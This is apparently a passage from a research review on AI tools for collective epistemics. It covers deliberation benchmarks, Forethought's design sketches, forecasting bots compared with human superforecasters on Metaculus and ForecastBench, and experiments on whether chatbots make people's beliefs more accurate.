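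Language models can summarise what thousands of participants have written. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* found this very promising, although limits on how much text the models of the time could take in affected the results. *Computing consensus* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that Polis's developers treat consensus as a pattern for a computer to find, when it used to be something people achieved by talking. The objection has some force, because two people can vote for the same statement for incompatible reasons and never discover this, and a summary might make the disagreement even harder to see.

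FLF also supported *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which compared political conversations with a chatbot to deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them argue in small groups and question rival experts, and then survey them again. The changes in opinion show roughly what the public might think if it had time to consider an issue.

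The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics from tax reform to how chatbots should behave. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six leading models. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked to the model about travel instead. The other participants talked for ten minutes on average, and about 44% of them said their views had changed. The average shifts on the proposals tended to resemble those in the original polls, and the link was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). There was no sign of a link in the control group.

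But the chatbots didn't bring people's opinions closer together. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, it barely changed (+0.03). Opinions became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them, while each person in this study spoke only to a chatbot.

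A deliberative poll is also not ground truth. If its briefing materials and a model leave out the same important fact, the poll and the model will agree and both mislead people. Hewitt and colleagues use the polls because people may accept the process as fair even when they dispute the right answer. The researchers warn developers not to train models to match the results.

### Forethought's five sketches

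On 25 December 2025, Forethought published *Design Sketches*, perhaps the fullest account of what supporters would like people to build. It describes five tools for collective epistemics, none of which helps people negotiate. The newsletter post *AI tools for collective epistemics* calls the designs "(overly-)specific", since they are meant mainly to inspire builders.

| Sketch | What people would see | One possible first step |
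|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Short notes beside misleading content anywhere on the internet | Better note-writing bots for X |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Marks on sentences that mislead or misrepresent a source | A button that checks whether a paper supports a claim |
| Reliability tracking | Ratings of public figures' past statements | Ratings of technology pundits |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Rankings of AI systems for qualities such as calibration and resistance to flattery | A single test for flattery |
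| Provenance tracing | The chain of sources behind a claim | A version of Wikipedia indexed by where its claims come from |

Reliability tracking would start from a database of everything a person has said in public. The software would sample dated claims and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the facts with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person did. The tool would combine these judgments into a rating for each kind of claim, and a browser extension would warn readers about people with bad records. Readers could open a rating, see how the model judged particular claims, and change the method. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result.

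Vague claims are harder to score. Forethought's best guess is that the tool should average over their plausible meanings. If a pundit said that AI would "transform" hospitals by 2025, and the model gave 60% of the weight to a weak reading that came true and 40% to a strong one that didn't, the claim would score 0.6. A pundit who is always vague would then rarely score very badly, so the tool could reward vagueness, which forecasting tournaments eliminate by requiring numbers. Forethought sees similar risks in people who say only boring things or delete old mistakes, and suggests tracking both. It also expects that unreliable people might sue, or set up rival tools that rate them more favorably.

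For some of the other tools, cost matters more. Someone who reads 30 pages of 20 sentences each in an hour gets through 600 sentences. If the rhetoric highlighter calls a model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word) each time, it uses 3 million tokens in that hour. Forethought estimated that this would cost at least a dollar at late-2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. A note on a popular post is far cheaper per reader, because the model writes it only once. At ten cents a post, the top of Forethought's range, a note that 10,000 people see costs a thousandth of a cent per reader.

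Provenance tracing is the most ambitious of the five. It would break documents into individual claims, follow each claim back through its citations, and score every source along the way. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that errors could accumulate. If a model handles each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten links in a chain right only about 60% of the time.

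Forethought hopes the tools will do most of their good by changing what people are willing to say. In what it calls a high-honesty equilibrium, lies are rare enough to be shocking and worth investigating, which keeps most public statements honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, people lie so often that nobody bothers to punish them. New technology might move a society from low to high honesty by making lies easier to detect.

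Deterring lies depends on the penalty for being caught as well as the chance of it. Suppose a politician gains 10 from a lie and would lose 50 if it were exposed. With a 10% chance of being caught, her expected loss is 5, so she is better off lying. At 30%, the expected loss is 15, so she is better off being honest. But if voters are so used to lying that she would lose only 5 from exposure, she gains from the lie even if she is certain to be caught. The tools should therefore work less well in low-honesty societies, which need them most, than in societies where people still care about honesty.

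Forethought admits that most people won't go looking for such tools. It suggests building them into platforms and browsers, or selling them first to people with an urgent need, such as investors who trade on companies' statements. Community Notes spread by being built into X, where users see the notes without installing anything.

### A year later

FLF doesn't seem to have published a full list of which projects continued or who uses them. Someone involved in running the fellowship wrote, in a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support. They were unsure whether there would be another fellowship, and FLF has apparently not announced a second cohort.

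Deep Future had its own website by the time of that reply. The *DeliberationBench* team published its study, code and data in 2026. The maker of the note-writing bot had hoped to raise money for an organisation that would improve the bot and bring the Community Notes algorithm to other social networks, but there is no sign that such an organisation was later announced.

The idea behind the bot did very well. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A small group of hobbyists and researchers, many of them anonymous, runs these bots. X had opened the system to everyone, so others would probably have built such bots without the fellowship, and FLF's money may only have made the first notes appear a little sooner.

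Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) announced FLF's next public step, a competition, on 4 June in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*. It set aside about $200,000 for ways of using AI to build reliable, reusable collections of evidence, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Entrants had to show how their methods would help people investigate the origins of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. The aim is close to that of Forethought's provenance tracing. The software would gather sources, map how their claims support or contradict one another, and help readers decide what to believe.

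The COVID-19 case shows why such a map could be useful. FLF's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* describes a $100,000 debate in early 2024 in which two people argued for more than 15 hours. Both judges decided that the virus had come from animals. Six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence gave results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. In this kind of analysis, people estimate how strongly each piece of evidence favours one origin over the other and multiply the estimates together, so their disagreements compound. If one person's estimate is ten times the other's on each of 23 pieces, their results end up 23 orders of magnitude apart. A good map could show them which pieces they disagree about, although it wouldn't settle who is right.

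On 1 October 2026 FLF announced awards of more than $200,000 and said it was still investing in the area. It hopes to use the winning methods for its own strategy, where it thinks they could influence millions of dollars of spending a year. But FLF asked judges to pick the winners, and there is no agreed answer on the origins of COVID-19 to check entries against, so the methods the judges found helpful may not be the ones that lead people to the truth. FLF suggests that winners might use their methods in forecasting, perhaps in competitions between bots, where events would eventually show how well they worked.

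## How well do AI systems forecast?

By late 2026, the best forecasting bots were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolved within a few months. It is much less clear how well they predict distant events, the effects of policies, or the progress of AI, which matter more to longtermists.

### How a forecasting bot works

Most bots are ordinary language models run by a program that guides them through a forecast. The program gives the model the question and the exact rules for deciding the answer. It searches for recent news, because the model's training data ends some months before the forecast. It then gets several forecasts from the model and combines them.

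Metaculus runs very simple bots as a standard of comparison. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* includes their instructions, which are about 30 lines long. Each bot gets the question, some background, a news summary and today's date. Before it answers, it has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The instructions add that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. Each bot does this five times and submits a combined forecast.

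Other bots do more research. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. Some developers also have their bots estimate a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. In a survey of entrants in a fall 2025 Metaculus bot tournament, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said their bots did this rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower-ranked half of the winners.

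Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example from July 2026. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, asked FutureSearch's bot how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the bot answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, vaccine research had failed for 50 years, and few people would regularly use a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. A bot from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement suggests that the bots reason much as a skilled person would, but all three could have made the same mistake.

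### Averaging and adjusting

Suppose a bot makes three forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, or squared errors, are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.087. The average forecast is 73.3%, which scores 0.071. The improvement of 0.016 equals the variance of the three forecasts (their average squared distance from their mean) and would be the same if the event didn't happen.

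An averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, whatever the outcome. It can score worse than the best member, as it does here, but nobody knows beforehand which member that will be. Averaging gains little when every forecast contains the same error, because the forecasts will be close together. That is a reason to combine models from different companies. The developer of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, included xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models' forecasts.

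Many developers then adjust the combined forecast. In Platt scaling, they compare a bot's past forecasts with what happened and estimate how much to stretch, shrink or shift its odds. If the bot tends to be overconfident, they might raise its odds to the power 0.8, which turns a forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) into about 85%. The Good Judgment Project had used a similar formula to make its crowd's forecasts more extreme. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016.

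Some developers also limit how confident a bot can be. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, multiplied by 100. A bot that moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 points if it is right and loses 230 if it is wrong. It can therefore lose more points from one misread rule or out-of-date article than it gains from many good forecasts.

### Early tests and leaked answers

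In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues tested a system that searched for news, reasoned about it and averaged several forecasts. They used 914 questions that forecasting platforms had published after the models' training data ended. The system's Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the platforms' human crowds. The best model without the system scored 0.208, so the system closed about half of the gap with the crowds.

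In another study published that year, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared the median forecast of 12 language models with that of 925 people on 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study with 31 questions can only detect a large difference.

Halawi's test was a backtest, meaning that the events had already happened and the researchers had to keep the answers from the model. This is hard because a search engine may misdate a page and let through an article written after the event, and developers may be wrong about when a model's training data ends. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the answer doesn't work well either. One study that Metaculus cites found a 52% difference in Brier scores between models that were pretending and models that really didn't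 know.

A few leaked answers are enough to change the result. Later in 2024, Long Phan and colleagues announced a bot that scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. A bot exactly as good as the crowd would have got about the same score as Phan's if it had found the answers to three or four of the questions. Phan's bot also beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which the researchers didn't apply to the crowd's forecasts. Halawi informally found that the result didn't replicate on other questions.

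In a more careful backtest, a system called the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. They also ran a live test on 64 market questions, but said this was too few to tell whether the system was better or worse than the market.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In its FutureEval tournaments, the ten best bots compete as a team against ten "Pros", people Metaculus selects for their record of accurate forecasts and clear explanations. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on separate questions, so they can't qualify through good luck on the questions used to compare the team with the Pros.

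In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public. The Pros forecast 99 of these. They had three days for each question, could see and discuss one another's forecasts, and could use AI. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half of that period, without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

The head-to-head score for an event that happens is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bot team's probability and p is the Pros'. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table shows the probability a bot team would have given to get its average score on a single event that happened, if the Pros had given it 80%.

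| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for the Pros? | Equivalent bot forecast if the Pros said 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 71.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 73.2% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 67.0% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 79.8% |

The spring result had a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, which is compatible with a modest lead for either side. A single question could have changed who won. If the bots had given a 1% chance to an event that happened and the Pros had given it 10%, the average would have moved by 2.3 points. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

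The newest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), show an even smaller gap between the Pros and the bots. The Pros' lead of 0.26 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and the bots' improvement since spring was also far from significant. Most of the gap closed between mid-2025 and early 2026.

The strongest individual forecasters were still people. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four of them did. The teams came close even though the individual Pros were clearly ahead in spring, possibly because the Pros could see one another's forecasts. That would make their forecasts more alike, so they would gain less from averaging than the bots did.

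Adding more bots to a team doesn't always improve its forecasts. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the best bot alone, but larger teams did progressively worse until their scores levelled off. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging guarantees a result at least as good as the typical member's, so a team whose typical member is poor can still score poorly.

### ForecastBench

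ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates the "dataset" questions from statistics such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The "market" questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Dataset questions mostly require looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits language models. Market questions more often concern one-off events, where judgment matters more.

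Models improved steadily on this benchmark. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081 (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute later found that the gap between models and superforecasters had narrowed to 0.017. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that models would catch up in November 2026 if the trend continued, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

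In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best system, Cassi's, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The superforecasters were still slightly ahead overall, but if Cassi's system were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14 to 16%, which is weaker support for equal accuracy but doesn't rule it out.

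ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. According to Lightning Rod Labs' *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*, the superforecasters scored 69.3 that summer, and the company's earlier model came fourth with 67.7. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 31 and 32 percentage points, respectively.

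A serious weakness of these comparisons is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the newest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common. The institute therefore adjusts scores for each question's difficulty, but admits that this gets less reliable with time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026.

Early rankings can also mislead. ForecastBench has a preliminary leaderboard based only on dataset questions, and 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on it in July. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models were ahead in March, but only one still was in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in finding fault, but the drop is documented.

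Its other objection, which is harder to answer, is that ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price for market questions, so a system can do well by copying that price. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The same article describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it.

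*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, checked how much ForecastBench entrants improved on the market price they had seen. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price. None clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without such a correction, about 25 of every 500 forecasters who were no better than the price would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% level. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the price.

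The best AI and the best people may be level on market questions only because both did little more than match the market. If so, their parity is weak evidence about which of them forecasts better without a market price. Decision makers often want forecasts on questions that have no market, where the difference could be larger. The Metaculus tournament is better evidence on this point because its bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, although some of its questions may have had market prices elsewhere.

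### Open competitions

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about 50 questions each season. In spring 2026, two people took the top places and Preseen's bot came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot was in first place, and bots held five of the top ten positions.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports those standings. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, and he had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but compares the Cup to an exhibition match because it isn't a strict head-to-head test. He also changed his mind about what makes a good forecaster. People often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a bot can do in half an hour what would take him a week.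 For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. It still had trouble with some web pages, was sometimes too confident, and occasionally applied probability incorrectly.

Some developers point to their profits instead. One told Alexander that a bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi. But profits depend on speed as well as accuracy. A bot can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week, so it could earn more than a person who was just as accurate. People whose bots lost money also have less reason to talk about them.

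Coefficient Giving had expected AI to match or outperform top superforecasters soon. On short-range public questions, the best bots have very probably matched them but haven't clearly outperformed them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of predictions of superintelligent AI, have argued that bots may never outperform them on geopolitical events, because such events are partly random and trained people already predict them nearly as well as possible. The results so far fit this view, but they would look the same if bots were passing the human level and continuing to improve. Alexander thinks the next two years should settle the question.

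### Better models or better tools?

A bot's accuracy depends on both the language model and the program around it. Metaculus's simple bots help separate the two, because Metaculus has kept nearly the same instructions since 2024 while trying new models. The best of these bots came fourth, sixth, first and second in the four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, so a new general model with a page of instructions could beat nearly all the competitors' specialised software.

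Other developers' bots then overtook the simple ones. The best simple bot came 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using a leading model, so their choice of model no longer distinguished them. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that the design of the surrounding program matters much more once everyone has a good model.

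The fall tournament gives the clearest estimate of how much a bot's design improves its score. The top five engineered bots using GPT-5 beat a simple bot with the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good engineering raises scores about as much as nine months of progress in general models. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the top five bots in a large field will have been lucky.

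In spring, part of the engineered bots' lead may also have come from newer models. Developers could update their bots during the season, but Metaculus left its own unchanged. Nine of the ten highest-placed developers in its survey used GPT-5.4, while the best simple bot used GPT-5.1.

The bot team closed the gap with the Pros by improving almost 19 points in the nine or ten months between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. If better general models added 0.9 points a month, they would account for 8 or 9 of those points, or a little under half, and better tools and luck would account for the rest. These shares are rough, because the monthly figure comes from a different kind of score and the earlier result could easily have been off by 8 points.

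The answer also depends on what counts as a tool. Even Metaculus's simple bots search the news, and they would do far worse without it. Removing search from the AIA Forecaster in a live test made its Brier score (lower is better) 3.6 times as high. More computing also helps. In spring, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 when Metaculus set it to reason at length and 4.6 on the standard setting, and the longer setting scored higher in all eight such comparisons.

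Good forecasting bots don't seem to take a lot of resources to build. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring. In the fall survey, hours spent on a bot barely correlated with its score, though everyone who spent more than 80 hours won a prize. In November 2026, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models were about six months behind the specialised bots, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

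### What the scores leave out

All these tests favour questions that resolve soon. The spring tournament covered events between January and May, and a system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. Some of the bots' advantage comes from keeping up with the news, which won't help much with questions about distant years such as 2040. Preseen's bot, for example, monitored Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travels.

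Today's bots are too new to have long-range results, and they are hard to backtest. Testing ten-year forecasts in 2026 would require a model trained only on text from 2016 or earlier, which would not be the same model as today's. Researchers can test forecasts of a year or so, but the record of human experts gives little reason to assume that the same skill applies further ahead.

Test questions also need clear answers, so organisers write precise rules for deciding the outcome and discard questions that turn out to be ambiguous. In the spring tournament, Metaculus cancelled 30 of 327 questions. Decision makers often care about things that are harder to define, such as whether a reform succeeded. They also have questions about their own organisations, such as whether a project will finish on time. Metaculus reviewed about 80 outside papers, articles and benchmarks and found none that tested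 bots on such internal questions using an organisation's private documents.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are even harder to evaluate, because scores barely distinguish a good forecast from one that badly understates the risk. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second has underestimated the risk tenfold, but her expected Brier score is worse by only (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. There is also about a 90% chance that the disaster won't happen within ten years, in which case she will have the better record.

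A government considering a new policy needs a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if it adopts the policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

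Even a correct conditional forecast can lead people to the wrong decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession before an election, and the opposition has an 80% chance of winning if there is one and a 20% chance if there isn't. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy the year after is 70% if there was a recession and 10% if there wasn't. A perfect forecaster would then put the chance of a bad economy at 58% if the opposition wins and 22% if it loses. Voters might conclude that the opposition ruins the economy, although in this example the election result has no effect on it.

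One remedy is to make separate forecasts for cases that differ only in who wins. If there is a recession, the forecast is 70% whoever wins, so the misleading difference disappears. But ten such yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. A bot could forecast them all, though it would still have to know which factors matter. To test whether AI can do this, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an election.

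### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI need to be good if they are to help society manage advanced AI, but their record is poor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025, but superforecasters had on average given a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6%.

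The mistakes continued even with better forecasters and tools. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. In November, a computer check by the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that a mathematician had found with Claude. Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

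Some experts he spoke to don't think this shows a problem with the forecasters. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Several surprises can also have a single cause. If a forecaster gives 5% to each of ten unrelated events, the chance that three or more happen is about 1%. But if all ten depend on whether AI research speeds up, there could be a 5% chance that they all happen. A list of failed forecasts about AI may therefore contain fewer separate mistakes than it seems to. This explanation is less convincing if the errors go in the same direction year after year, because forecasters have had time to adjust.

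Another possible cause is the habit of expecting little to change. This habit improves forecasts in most fields but would worsen them in a field that is changing unusually fast. Metaculus builds it into its simple bots' instructions. AI specialists, including people who worry about AI safety, have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. If this habit is the reason, a bot that reasons like a superforecaster could make the same mistake.

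This leaves people unsure when to believe a bot. Alexander asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's bot gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's allies were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the bots probably weren't reliable on this kind of question. That is reasonable, given how little anyone has tested them on such questions, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the bots' forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

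## Do AI tools make people's own beliefs more accurate?

A bot can forecast as well as the best people without making its users better informed. Users might ignore a good answer, accept a bad one, or ask only for arguments that support what they already think. Researchers need questions with known answers and a comparison group that doesn't use the tool to find out whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate. Many experiments instead measure whether people changed their minds, agreed with one another or liked the AI, all of which can happen while their beliefs become less accurate.

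### Forecasting with an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's value in roubles and how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that December. They randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. One was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

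People with the superforecasting assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the deliberately bad assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two wasn't significant. This is odd, because the bad assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. It overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471%, while the good one overestimated it by 20%. Perhaps many people had no idea how large some of these numbers were, so even a poor estimate kept them from guessing wildly. On some questions, outliers made the groups' average errors differ by up to a thousandfold, and the researchers had to change their planned method for handling outliers.

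One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, strongly affected the result. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, which is closer to what one would expect. But the researchers ran that analysis after seeing the data. Every group in the experiment also had a chatbot, so it compares a helpful chatbot with an unhelpful one.

Now that bots forecast so well, it also matters whether people using AI do better than the AI would alone. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested this in a pilot study in Berkeley, California. Teams of three, some with a language model, discussed ten questions from Polymarket, and each member then entered a forecast. Ming afterwards sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always forecasting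 50% would score 25.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone | – | 5.5 |
| The market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than the people without it, and most of them would have done better to submit the model's forecast unchanged. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to reinforce their opinion rather than challenge it, as they should have.

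The nine people who reasoned with the AI did very well, but their way of working may not have been the cause, because they also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. Two of the groups had only nine people each, and teammates' forecasts aren't independent. Ming also didn't fix when people made their forecasts relative to the market price, but plans to in a larger study.

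Another 30 people used a model that withheld answers and asked questions to make them think. Those who would probably have copied an answer if given one scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction with this model at about 1 or 2 out of 10, so a company that wants happy customers has little reason to offer such a tool, even if it turned out to teach people something.

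People who rely on AI might also lose skill. Among seven of Ming's volunteers, those who mostly copied the AI showed 43% less of a type of brain activity that may reflect mental effort, but Ming considers the measure contested. Less effort on one task also isn't a loss of skill. To show a loss, researchers would have to let people use AI for several weeks, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. Neither forecasting experiment did this.

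### Looking up facts

Ordinary chatbots seem to inform people on questions that already have answers. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about political issues, researched some of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this happened on all four issues, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

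But the gains were almost exactly the same with a search engine. Taylor and Richey found a similar result in *AI chatbots and political learning*, which reports two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but overall about as much as people who used Google. Since most people can already search the web, chatbots may add almost nothing to what they would have learned anyway. The effect would be larger if people asked chatbots about things they would not have searched for, but an experiment that assigns the topics can't detect this.

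Asking people whether they learned something is a poor substitute for testing them. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Its users were very satisfied, and typically gave 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood the political landscape better. Daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain. They may have been better at getting useful answers, or just thought more highly of chatbots.

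### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI greatly reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory, by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments. Many psychologists had assumed that facts do little to change believers' minds, because such beliefs meet psychological needs.

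Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans and tried to find out why it works. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model summarised the theory, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and rated their confidence again. In the second of two experiments, which used GPT-5.2, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. In a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, it fell by 1.4 points. Among people who started above 50, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

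The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Conversations worked about as well when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. A single written message had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. The only large drop, from 10.9 points to 3.8, came when the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoning. So facts seem to account for most of the effect, though the other features may still matter somewhat, because most of these comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect.

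The fall in belief usually made people more accurate, because most of the theories people name in such experiments are false. In a related set of experiments, an AI fact-check rated 91% of them false and 2% true. But the AI argued against whatever theory the participant named, so it would also have argued against a correct suspicion. The average believer also still thought the theory more likely true than not afterward. If the theory is false, a person who moves from 80.5% to 65.9% improves her Brier score from 0.65 to 0.43, while someone who had no idea and said 50% would get 0.25.

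These experiments measured belief only immediately after the conversation, and they mostly concerned familiar theories that others had already debunked. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of two attacks, when few facts were available. They recruited 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the AI reduced belief by 7.0 points more than a chat about something else in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more, respectively, than a list of the known facts.

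After the attack on Trump, the AI had little evidence to offer, so it more often urged people to wait for better information. That is good advice even when nobody knows the answer. But the researchers couldn't yet check who was right, so they were measuring whether people became more cautious, not whether their beliefs became more accurate.

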